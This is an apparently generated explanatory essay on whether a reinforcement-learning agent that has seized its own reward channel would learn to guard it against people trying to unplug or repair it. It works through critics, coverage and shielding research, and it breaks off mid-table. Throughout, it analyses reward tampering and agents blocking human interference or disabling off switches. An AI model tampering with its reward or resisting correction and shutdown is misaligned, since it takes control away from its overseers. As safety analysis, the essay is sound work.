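# Whether a learned critic values threats to a reward channel it has never seen fail

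## How a critic learns, and what it means to protect a reward channel

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which actions to take from a numerical signal, the reward. AI safety researchers have long considered the possibility that a capable agent might take control of the machinery that produces the reward and hold the number at its maximum, instead of doing the work that earns it. It is much less clear what the agent would do next. People may try to unplug or repair the machinery, and an agent that predicts a loss from their interference has a reason to stop them. But the agent learns to predict reward from the reward it receives, and after a successful takeover that reward may never fall again. It is an open question whether anything in the agent's training would then lead it to predict a loss when someone tries to unplug the machinery.

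### Reward, return and the critic

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action according to its policy (its rule for acting) and receives a reward. Good actions often pay off late, so the agent aims at the return: the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where gamma (γ), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever. It also has a reading as mortality, since a discount factor of γ amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. At 0.99 the agent in effect counts on about 100 more steps. (That assumed chance of ending is the same whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason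 to guard anything.)

The return depends on rewards that have not arrived yet, so the agent has to estimate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes three basic methods. If the agent knows exactly how its environment works, it can calculate the expected return. If it can play through whole episodes, it can average the returns it got, which is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton formalized in 1988, uses the next estimate to correct the current one after every step, so it needs neither exact knowledge of the environment nor whole episodes.

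The critic is the learned function that makes these estimates. It may give one number for each state, called a state value (V), or one for each action in a state, called an action value (Q). An action value is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Many systems pair the critic with an actor, which selects the actions.

After each step, a temporal-difference learner compares the critic's prediction with a better-informed one, namely the reward that just arrived plus the discounted prediction for the next state, s′. The gap is the temporal-difference error:

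error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic predicts 80 for the current state. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state for which the critic predicts 90. The better-informed estimate for the first state is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, so the error is 10.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic raises its prediction by a tenth of that error, to 81.01. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes an actor-critic arrangement in which the same error is also the actor's feedback. The error here is positive, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action.

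Everything in that update comes from a step the agent took. Q-learning, a common method for learning action values, is a partial exception. Its target uses the highest prediction among the next state's actions, so the prediction for an untried action can affect the value of a tried one. The untried action still gets no correction of its own. If the critic is a table with one entry for each state and action, the untried action's entry keeps its initial value.

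Most modern critics are neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) gives the standard training method, which is to adjust the network's weights in small steps that reduce the squared error of its predictions. The same weights serve every state, so correcting the prediction for one state also changes the predictions for others, including states the agent has never visited. A network critic therefore makes a prediction for any new situation, even if that prediction has never been checked against a reward.

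### Learning with and without a world model

An agent that learns only from such updates is model-free. It learns which actions have gone well but has no separate model of what leads to what. A model-based agent, as Murphy describes it, first learns how states follow from actions and what reward each brings, then uses that world model to work out a policy, often by searching through imagined sequences of actions. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a design in which the world model and the value function are separate data structures in the agent's code. In a model-free agent, foresight may or may not emerge somewhere inside the network. Chess and Go programs don't have to learn their model, because the programmer can write down the rules. An agent in the physical world does, as the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen points out in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input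 Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A learned model can have gaps, and it could have them in its account of the machinery behind the agent's own reward.

### The reward channel and its seizure

The reward channel is the whole chain of hardware and software that produces the reward number and delivers it to the learner. It might run from a camera, through a scoring program and a cable, to the computer where the agent learns.

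Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat failures of this chain mathematically. One of their examples is a house robot which discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. They separate the true reward, which reflects what the designers wanted, from the observed reward, which is what reaches the agent, and connect the two with a corruption function:

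observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

Where the channel works properly, C_s doesn't change the number. In the shower, it changes every number to 1. An agent that hijacks its channel has reached or created states like the shower.

Everitt and colleagues judge agents by true reward, as designers would. The critic has no access to true reward and learns only from observed reward. A robot in the shower may be failing at everything its owner cares about while its critic correctly predicts high observed reward. Observed reward is what matters for deciding what the agent itself would protect, so "reward" from here on means observed reward.

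This kind of interference is usually called wireheading, after experiments with electrodes in the brain. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites Olds and Milner, who in 1954 put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and gives a software counterpart in which an agent replaces its reward program with one that always returns the maximum. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the measurement itself, from other kinds of reward hacking, such as when a game-playing agent exploits a badly chosen score but leaves the measurement intact.

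The seizure is the moment when the agent gains control of its reward channel and sets reward to the maximum. Pinned reward is reward that stays at the maximum at every step afterwards. Even with the agent in control, the cable can come out, the power can fail, or an engineer can restore the original program. Such an event is a threat if it will probably stop or lower the reward unless the agent averts it.

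Protective motivation is a tendency to avert threats because the agent predicts a lower return otherwise. This requires the agent to value the threat, which means predicting a lower return from ignoring it than from averting it. An agent might also avert threats for reasons unrelated to predicted loss, which would not count as protective motivation. For example, a robot trained to push away anything that touches its casing would also push away an engineer, out of habit.

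### Guarding the channel or going idle

Opinions differ on what the agent would do after the seizure. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent has an incentive to take over its own reward. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation that it would then use all the energy it could get to protect the source of that reward. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward button alignment* (2025), likewise expects an agent trained with a physical reward button to seize the button and remove any humans who might interfere with it.

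Others expect the agent to go idle. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a question on the forum LessWrong, treats it as common sense that such an AI would "brick" itself, losing interest in everything else. If the agent expects the maximum reward from every option, it has no reason to prefer one over another.

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing what the best policy would do with what a critic trained on the agent's own data would predict. The best policy depends only on the environment. If interference would reduce reward by more than stopping it would, the best policy stops it, whatever the agent has experienced. The critic's predictions depend on which states the agent visited, what rewards it received there, and how its learning method generalizes to other states. Guarding the channel can therefore be clearly optimal even when nothing in the critic's predictions reflects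 that. So a proof that the best policy guards the channel does not settle how a trained agent behaves, unless training also brings the critic's predictions close to the truth about threats the agent has never let succeed.

### A hand on the cable

A small example puts numbers on the difference. An agent has seized its reward channel and receives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99. If the channel stays intact, the return is

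1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Now someone reaches for the cable that carries the reward. The agent can block the hand or ignore it. Either way the reward for the present step still arrives. Blocking keeps the channel intact, so its value is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the agent ignores the hand, then with probability 0.5 the cable comes out and reward is zero forever, and with probability 0.5 nothing happens and the channel is worth 100 as before. On average the next state is worth 50, and the value of ignoring is

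1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5

(This assumes that the threat comes once, or that the agent blocks any later ones. An agent that ignored a fresh reach at every step could expect a return of only about 2.)

These are the true values, which a perfectly informed critic would predict. The agent can behave well by its own standards even if its critic's predictions are far from them. Blocking doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher prediction will block if the critic predicts 100 for blocking and 99 for ignoring. Pinned reward makes this situation more common than it would be in ordinary life. Before the seizure, an agent that stopped to guard a cable would have lost time for the work that earned its reward, but afterwards it has no such work.

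An agent with a Boltzmann policy picks actions at random but favours those with higher predictions, so the size of the gap between predictions also matters. In Murphy's example, the predictions are 4.90 and 5.10, and the better action has a probability of only 0.55. If the critic predicts exactly 100 for both actions, even a strict maximizer has no reason to prefer blocking, and its choice depends on whatever rule or accident breaks the tie.

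The argument then depends on whether the critic can learn the second number, a value near 50.5 for ignoring the hand, from trials in which the agent ignores it. In principle it can. Over many trials, and once the critic had learned that a dead channel is worth nothing, half of its targets for ignoring the hand would be 100 and half would be 1, which average 50.5. But in the example the loss is permanent, and temporal-difference learning is slow to learn from it. Suppose the critic is a table that has never been trained on a dead channel and still predicts 100 for it. On the step when the cable comes out, the agent receives its last reward of 1, and the error is 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. On the next step the reward is zero, but the error is only −1, because the critic still predicts 100 for the step after that. At a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for the dead channel takes about 700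 steps to fall by half. The value of ignoring the hand falls even later, when training returns to that earlier step, for instance by replaying it from stored experience, and by then the agent has no reward left to protect.

### Where the lower value could come from

An agent whose reward is still pinned has not been through such a loss since the seizure, so if its critic predicts less than 100 for ignoring the hand, that prediction must come from something else. It could come from experience before the seizure, when reward still rose and fell. Cables may have come loose and operators may have paused the agent, and the agent could learn from the gap when the reward came back. If a hand near the cable preceded some of those interruptions, the critic may have learned a low value for ignoring it, and may still predict that value when a hand appears again.

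Even if the agent has never seen a cable pulled, it may have learned that collisions, flat batteries and lost games end badly. A neural network might generalize from those lessons and assign a low value to situations where the reward channel is threatened, or it might equally generalize from a long run of perfect reward and assign them a high value. Byrnes considers this the main uncertainty about such agents. In his account, the agent chooses a plan by generalizing from its current world model and value function, and temporal-difference learning corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan. He adds that predicting how a learned function will generalize to unfamiliar situations "is always hard".

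The remaining candidate is an explicit world model. A planning agent could simulate the hand grabbing the cable and pulling it out, which stops the reward, and calculate 50.5 without ever having experienced a loss. To do this, its model has to include the cable as a cause of the reward. Its reward predictor also has to output 0 for the simulated dead channel, even though every reward since the seizure has been 1.

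## What a record of constant reward leaves undetermined

After the seizure the agent keeps acting, and its critic keeps training on the results. A short argument suggests that this training can't teach the critic to value a threat, however long it goes on:

1. Since the seizure, every reward the agent has received has been 1.
2. The critic's predictions change only in response to the rewards the agent receives and the critic's own predictions for the states the agent reaches.
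3. A long run of 1s fits a world in which ignoring a threat is harmless, and it fits a world in which ignoring it is costly just as well.

So if the critic predicts a loss from ignoring a threat, that prediction didn't come from anything that happened after the seizure.

Premise 1 is the definition of pinned reward. Premise 2 describes a model-free learner, but a planning agent may be able to calculate a loss it has never experienced. Premise 3 needs the most care because it holds for only some histories.

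### Where the critic settles

Suppose that reward is 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the critic still predicts 80 for every state the agent visits, a leftover from leaner times. The better-informed prediction is 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2, so the error is 0.2 and the critic creeps upward. More generally, if the prediction for the next state is off from 100 by some amount d, the target is off by slightly less:

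1 + 0.99 × (100 + d) = 100 + 0.99d

As long as the agent keeps revisiting the same states, the gap between the critic's predictions and 100 shrinks, whether the predictions started too high or too low. It shrinks as slowly as the prediction for the dead channel did in the earlier example, halving after about 700 updates of each state. When the predictions reach 100, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0, and the critic stops changing. A neural network reaches 100 only approximately. An actor that learns from the same error stops changing too, because no action turns out better or worse than the critic predicted.

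For the states the agent visits, under the policy it follows, 100 is the right answer. The critic hasn't made a mistake yet.

### Two worlds with the same data

In one possible world, the cable is bolted in place, so a hand that reaches for it can't pull it out, and ignoring the hand is worth 100. In another, as in the earlier example, the hand pulls the cable out half the time, and ignoring it is worth 50.5. The agent has blocked every hand so far in both worlds, so its records are identical.

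A learner that works from the record alone therefore gives the same estimate, x, for the value of ignoring the hand in both worlds. Its error is the distance from x to 100 in the bolted world and from x to 50.5 in the other. Those distances add up to at least 49.5, so one of them is at least 24.75. The best compromise is x = 75.25, which is wrong by 24.75 in both worlds. Neither a larger network nor another million blocked hands would help, because the record would still be the same in both worlds. A learner that randomizes has the same distribution of estimates in both worlds, so its average error is also at least 24.75 in one of them.

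Theorists use the same technique to prove limits on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026), for example, counts the possible worlds consistent with a dataset to derive a lower bound on the data any algorithm needs.

This argument limits how accurate the critic can be, but it doesn't settle whether the agent goes idle. As before, a strict maximizer will block the hand if the critic predicts anything below 100 for ignoring it, and blocking is a best choice in both worlds. The record doesn't determine whether the prediction is below 100, so that must depend on something else in the learner, such as its initial values, the way its network extrapolates, or a prior belief about danger.

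### Coverage

Coverage is the set of states and actions that the training data contain. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives a standard measure of how well a dataset covers a particular policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data. On the record of an agent that has blocked every hand, this ratio is small for the policy "always block" and infinite for the policy "ignore the hand", which takes an action that never appears in the data.

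Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the data include everything that any policy might do, from single-policy coverage, where they include what one good policy does. All-policy coverage is hard to achieve in Go, for example, because some policy can reach almost every combination of position and move. Che also collects cases in which, without coverage, no algorithm can solve every task with a reasonable amount of data, even when the learner's function class contains the true value function of every policy. So a critic can fail to learn about a danger even when it is complex enough to represent it.

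*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), however, reports a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that single-policy coverage is both necessary and sufficient for learning a near-optimal policy from fixed data. Without it, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the policy that collected the data. An agent that has always blocked meets this condition, since always blocking is a best policy in both worlds and its data cover it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) adds that pessimistic algorithms, which assign low values to whatever lies outside the data, can compete with the best policy that the data cover. Pessimism would keep this agent blocking. But ignoring a hand would get a low value because of this design rule, which would also give a low value to any other action the agent had never tried, however harmless.

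*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) gives a result closer to pinned reward. The data come only from the routine that a good policy has settled into, and don't show how the policy got there or what happens when it is knocked out. Even unlimited data of this kind can leave any algorithm with a policy whose average reward is 1/2 below the best, because the data contain no examples of recovering after leaving the routine. An agent with pinned reward has a similar record, with endless data from when the channel is intact and none from after a failure.

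### What the agent has already met

How much the record leaves open depends on what the agent has met since the seizure.

If no hand has ever come near the cable, the record doesn't include that state or any action taken in it. A tabular critic therefore still has its initial values for both blocking the hand and ignoring it.

If hands have appeared and the agent has blocked them all, the data cover the threatened state thoroughly. A state-value critic correctly predicts 100 for that state, because a state value is the expected return under the current policy, and the current policy blocks. The prediction therefore doesn't drop when a hand appears, and the error stays at zero. Only the value of ignoring the hand would reflect the danger. An action-value critic has an estimate of that value, though the agent's experience never corrects it, while a state-value critic has no separate estimate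 of it. An agent with a state-value critic could keep blocking for years out of habit, but this wouldn't be protective motivation, because no predicted loss drives the habit. If the habit faded, nothing in the critic would restore it until a hand got through.

Suppose instead that the agent has ignored some hands and nothing happened. After each one, the critic's target for ignoring is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so its prediction moves toward 100. If ignoring a hand made the agent lose its channel half the time, five harmless hands in a row would have a probability of about 3%, so such a run is evidence that the cable is bolted. Premise 3 therefore fails here, in a way that makes the critic more complacent about hands.

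The evidence is weaker when a threat is dangerous but seldom succeeds. Say an ignored hand pulls out the cable once in a hundred times. An agent that ignores 20 hands then has an 82% chance of seeing no failure, and its critic moves toward 100 every time. The true value of ignoring one hand is 99.01, so the critic ends up off by only about 1. For an agent that always takes the better action, though, that difference of 1 is the whole reason to block. (How much a run of luck should reassure an agent that would have lost its channel without it is a problem for Bayesian reasoning about danger.)

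### Would exploration reveal the danger?

The obvious objection is that learning agents don't always take the action they value most. Many choose at random a small fraction of the time, to find out about actions they would otherwise neglect. Suppose the agent chooses at random between blocking and ignoring in 1% of cases. It then ignores one hand in 200, and half of those hands pull out the cable, which makes about one failure per 400 threats. It seems, then, that the agent will eventually find out what happens when the cable is pulled out.

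If the failure is permanent, the critic learns about it too late for the agent to protect the reward channel. Exploration before the failure makes the critic worse. As long as reward is at the maximum, every hand that the agent has ignored by chance must have been harmless, and each one pushed the critic's value for ignoring hands closer to 100. On average, one such misleading example occurs before the failure. An agent with full control of its own machinery might also switch off its random choices, which would leave it with no data on ignoring hands.

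The critic can learn from failures that end. Suppose someone plugs the cable back in after 10 steps. The agent loses about 9.5 in discounted reward during the outage, which happens half the time, so ignoring the hand is worth about 95.3. The agent experiences both the drop and the recovery, and afterwards it still has a channel to guard. At one failure per 400 threats, the critic might need thousands of threats to get close to 95.3, but any estimate clearly below 100 is enough to make the agent block. The agent can learn this because, strictly speaking, its reward is no longer pinned once it lives through outages.

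The same goes for an agent that gets many runs. If the agent trains in a simulation that restarts after every disaster, or if many copies share one critic, the critic can still learn from a failure that is permanent for one run. Most reinforcement learning works this way, which may be why the objection sounds natural. After a seizure in the physical world, however, there might be no second run.

### Agents whose mistakes someone blocked

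Safety researchers have trained agents that never see the outcome they are supposed to avoid, because a person or a program stops them from taking dangerous actions. After a seizure, the agent stops the people instead, but the data similarly contain no examples of the bad outcome.

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched agents learn three Atari games and intercepted every action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The human substituted a safe action and replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over the blocking. The Pong and Space Invaders agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game.

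The Pong agent learned to avoid a zone it had never entered. It attempted a catastrophe in about one observation in 166 early on, and later in about one in 100,000. It could learn this because each blocked attempt brought a penalty, so the critic learned a value for an action whose real consequences never occurred. Saunders and colleagues say that otherwise, a model-free agent without prior knowledge has to try a catastrophic action, or one much like it, and experience the consequences before it learns to stay away.

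Their Space Invaders agent also encountered a narrower range of situations as it learned. The catastrophe was shooting its own defensive barriers. Once the human had blocked and penalized shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours of labelling to get examples from those two, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right instead. Saunders and colleagues generalized in a 2018 summary of the work that once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience no longer includes the catastrophic action.

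Every blocked attempt in these experiments carried a penalty, so we can't tell from them what an agent learns from blocking alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to update an agent after a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, overrules it. The designer can punish the action the agent proposed, and the agent then learns that the action is unsafe without ever suffering its consequences. Or the designer can credit the proposed action with the reward that the safe substitute earned, but then the agent never has to learn to avoid the unsafe action, and the shield has to stay on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the critic learn from the executed action, and not only from the proposed one. If it learns from the executed action alone, the proposed one gets no update.

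*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ran the missing comparison on a two-player version of the game Snake, with a shield that prevented collisions. One of its agents had a reward scheme that encouraged reckless play. After training, the researchers switched the shield off and let each version of this agent play 1,000 games:

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
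|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty for blocked actions | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |

With the shield on, the three versions perform almost equally well, so no one could tell from their everyday performance which had learned about collisions. With the shield off, the agent that never received a penalty does worst, and the agent that actually crashed during training does best. The penalty closes only part of the gap. The agent that crashed had favourable conditions for exploration, because it could lose a game and start a new one.

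The size of the penalty also matters. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight while a safety filter corrected dangerous commands. They subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with the size of the correction. With a weak penalty, the average return was 212.6 out of a possible 250 with the filter on, and 11.2 with it off. With a penalty 100 times stronger, it was 210.7 whether the filter was on or off, although results without the filter varied a lot between runs. Without the filter, all the drones broke the safety limits at least some of the time.

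None of this is a problem if the protection is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can train behind a perfect filter, without knowing about the filter or the danger, and still perform as well as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place. A seized agent that has locked its cable in a steel box is in a similar position. It can ignore every hand that reaches for the cable, and its critic will correctly predict 100 for doing so. If the lock wears out, that prediction becomes false, and the agent can't learn this in advance from its past rewards.

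Later systems mostly teach the lesson deliberately. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier robot-training method, RLIF, that gives a negative reward whenever a human intervention begins. That remedy depends on a working reward channel. Once the agent has set the channel to the maximum, a blocked threat earns a reward of 1 like everything else, so the agent is in the same position as the Snake player that got no penalty. *FAITH* (2026) instead trains a separate safety critic and keeps old records of unsafe situations in the training data, so that the data still covers danger as the agent's behaviour changes. An agent built this way might still predict harm correctly after a seizure, but only if the seizure left both the safety signal and the old records intact.

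### When the update rule leaves interference out

Even interference that an agent experiences repeatedly may not affect its values. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study environments in which something, such as a supervisor, can replace the agent's chosen action with another. They find that the update rule determines whether the agent takes these replacements into account.

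Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, even if a supervisor always prevents it from doing so. Q-learning therefore converges to the values of a world without a supervisor. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of one next action. It accounts for future interference if that is the action actually carried out, but not if it is the action the agent's policy selected. Methods that skip such predictions and search directly for the policy with the highest total reward account for all interference.

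Langlois and Everitt confirmed the difference in small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could halt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, while Sarsa with executed actions disabled it. Another world contained whisky, which gave a small reward but made the agent's later actions largely random. Q-learning drank the whisky, and Sarsa with executed actions avoided it. Q-learning did not account for interference with its later actions, which made it safe to switch off but also led it to impair itself.

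Pulling the reward cable changes what follows from the agent's action without replacing the action, so Q-learning can learn about it if it gets the data. An engineer who took over the agent's robot arm would be replacing its actions. A Q-learning agent that had experienced both kinds of interference might therefore guard its cable and yet see no value in keeping control of its arm. Designers can partly control this. If they record the action the agent proposed instead of the one executed, an override becomes an ordinary consequence of the proposed action. In treating the safety filter as part of the environment, Oh and colleagues do essentially this, and the usual convergence guarantees then carry over.

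The Q-learning guarantee depends on coverage, because it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt point out that occasional random choices don't ensure this when something can replace the agent's actions. For example, if a supervisor always overrides a forbidden action, that action never appears in the data.

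## The value a critic gives by default to threats it has never met

When the agent has never let a threat run its course, the predicted value depends on the critic's initial predictions, how corrections for familiar situations spread to unfamiliar ones, and whether the designers added a rule that lowers predictions for the latter. None of these depends on the cable, so incidental design choices can determine whether the agent guards its reward channel.

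### Starting values

Suppose an agent with a tabular critic has blocked every hand so far, and its entry for blocking has climbed to 100. If the designers initially filled the table with zeros, the entry for ignoring a hand is still 0, so the agent keeps blocking. If they filled it with 100s, that entry is still 100, and the agent has no preference between blocking and ignoring. The true value of ignoring a hand in the earlier example was 50.5, so the first table is off by 50.5 and the second by 49.5. The table of 100s is slightly more accurate, but it gives the agent no reason to guard the cable.

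The agent with the table of zeros does assign the threat a low value, but it would predict the same return for waving at the hand, or for any other action it had never tried when a hand appeared.

The agent's caution also depends on its first choice, so two identical agents could end up treating their cables in opposite ways. When the first hand appears, blocking and ignoring both have a value of 0, and the agent has to pick at random. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with two actions, one with a reward of 0.1 and the other with a reward of 1. A greedy agent that starts with both values at 0 repeats whichever action it tries first forever, even if it is the worse one, because that action's value has risen above 0. With the cable, a single block raises the entry for blocking from 0 to 10 (at a learning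 rate of 0.1), and the agent blocks from then on. If it ignores the first hand and the cable happens to stay in, the entry for ignoring rises to 10 instead, and the agent ignores every hand until one pulls the cable out.

Neural network critics usually start with predictions near 0. Rashid and colleagues point out that this is pessimistic where rewards are never negative, because 0 is then the lowest possible return, though designers seldom intend the pessimism. Unlike a table, a network doesn't keep its starting values for untried actions. Rashid and colleagues set ten networks to start with high outputs and trained them on the same few data points. Away from those points, the networks made very different predictions, and many no longer predicted any high values.

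### How familiar states pull up an unfamiliar one

A very small critic shows how far corrections can spread. Suppose its prediction for each state is the sum of two adjustable numbers, a bias b that all states share and a private number w that belongs to that state alone:

V(state i) = b + wᵢ

All of these numbers start at 0. The agent visits k states, each worth 100, and every correction changes b and the visited state's w by the same amount. The bias takes part in every correction, so at any moment it equals the sum of all the private numbers. Training ends when b + wᵢ = 100 for every visited state, which makes each wᵢ equal to 100 − b. The bias is k times as large:

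b = k(100 − b), so b = 100k / (k + 1)

An unmet state's private number is still 0, so the critic predicts b for it. After two visited states the prediction is 66.7, and after 99 it is 99. (The derivation doesn't depend on where the targets come from. It therefore also holds for temporal-difference learning, whose targets include the critic's own predictions, as long as training converges.)

The calculation is the same if each private number belongs to a state-action pair. The critic then values blocking, which the agent has done, at 100, and ignoring, which it hasn't done, at 100/(k + 1) less. An agent that always picks the higher-valued action will block whether the shortfall is 1 or 33. But real predictions fluctuate, because every training step slightly changes the network's weights. In the table, the noise in each of the two predictions is assumed to be independent and normally distributed,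 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Visited pairs (k) | Prediction for ignoring | Shortfall | Chance that blocking still ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | almost 100% |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 76% |
| 999 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 9,999 | 99.99 | 0.01 | 50.3% |

So this accidental protection wears off as the agent's run of perfect reward takes in more situations. It also depends entirely on the start from zero. If b had started at 100, the critic would have made no errors, and it would have predicted 100 for unmet states from the beginning. (A critic that has just been through a seizure starts from whatever it had learned before.)

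### Drift towards the average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that deep networks' predictions tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on inputs that differed from the training data to varying degrees, such as noisy photographs, or sketches of objects that the networks had seen only in photographs. The constant was usually close to the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would have the lowest average error on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. When training minimizes squared error, this guess is the average of the training targets.

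Kang and colleagues propose an explanation similar to what happens in the small critic above. A trained network's weights respond mainly to patterns common in its training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant guess.

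After the seizure, the critic's targets settle at 100, so the best constant guess is 100. A critic whose predictions converged fully to that constant would predict 100 for ignoring an unfamiliar threat, so the agent would have no reason to avert it.

In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, though, the drift made a system more cautious. A network predicted the reward for each possible label of a picture. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten possible labels, the average reward for any given label was −3.5. As the pictures got noisier, the predictions sank towards −3.5 and the system declined to answer more often. This caution came from the wrong answers in the training data. After the seizure, an agent's new data contain no bad outcomes to lower the average, so any similar caution would depend on its old data. If a tenth of the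 critic's training data still came from before the seizure, with an average target of 60, and the rest averaged 100, the best constant guess would be 96. The critic would then rate an unfamiliar response below a familiar one worth 100.

The drift has exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier pushed its predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages gave higher estimates when the researchers added speckled noise to the faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A threat might likewise contain a feature that the critic had learned to rate low, which would pull its prediction away from 100. A bigger limitation is that all of these networks were supervised and learned from fixed labels, whereas a critic's targets change as it trains. Kang and colleagues left Q-learning to future work.

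### When untried actions look too good

Experiments on critics themselves give less orderly results. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained agents to control the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from stored data alone. One agent learned from the same data, at the same time, as the agent collecting it, but did much worse in every trial. Another learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began to choose actions the expert hadn't taken, because its critic overrated them, and its value estimates grew without limit.

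A critic's errors about untried actions can go in either direction, but an agent that picks the action with the highest prediction favors overestimates. Suppose a hand appears and the agent has ten untried responses, each with an independent, even chance of a prediction above blocking's 100. The chance that at least one looks better than blocking is 1,023 in 1,024. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that the error spreads in Q-learning because the overrated action's value also enters the target for the preceding state.

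Fujimoto and colleagues note that an agent that is free to act can correct such mistakes by trying the overrated action and learning its actual value. A seized agent is free to act, but its pinned reward interferes with this correction. Suppose the critic predicts 105 for ignoring a hand. Harmless hands move this prediction towards 100 but never below it, so the critic keeps valuing ignoring above blocking until a hand pulls the cable out.

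*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) traces some of the overestimates to the shape of the learned function. A common type of network continues its trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, so values that are rising there keep rising outside the data. In one hopper dataset, the recorded actions had an average size of 62% of the maximum, while the actions that the critic rated highest averaged 95%. Layer normalization, a widely used remedy that keeps a network's outputs within bounds, only lowered the critic's average to 94%.

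If a critic's values have settled at 100 throughout its data, it has no rising trend to extrapolate, so pinned reward should weaken this source of overestimates. This is an inference, because some actions in these tasks did earn more than others. Slopes learned before the seizure could also survive in parts of the network that the new data never correct.

Other designs limit how much the critic's errors matter. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of using a critic to improve a proposed action. The method that followed the critic's slope outside the data produced the actions least like any in the dataset, and they performed poorly. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an actor that imitates the data proposes a few actions and the critic only ranks them. Even a plain Q-learning critic,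 with no protection against overrating untried actions, does well in this design. If a seized agent built this way had always blocked hands before, it would seldom consider ignoring one, whatever its critic predicted. It would be guarding the cable out of habit, though, and an agent that had always sat still would be just as unlikely to consider blocking.

### Pessimism by design

When an agent can't safely test the actions it overrates, designers often use pessimistic methods. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the critic's training that lowers the values of actions the policy favours but the data lack. Other methods subtract more from the values of actions that are rarer in the data, or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

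Pessimism can take over the job of the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on standard datasets after replacing the recorded rewards with wrong ones. In one version every reward was 0. In another the rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and in a third they were the true rewards with the sign reversed, so that the agent earned most for doing badly. On the hopper task, the robot has to move forward as fast as it can without falling over, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps unless it falls. These are the results for a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC on data from a mediocre policy, with scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

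| Policy | Score | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The policy that collected the data | 44.3 | 457 |
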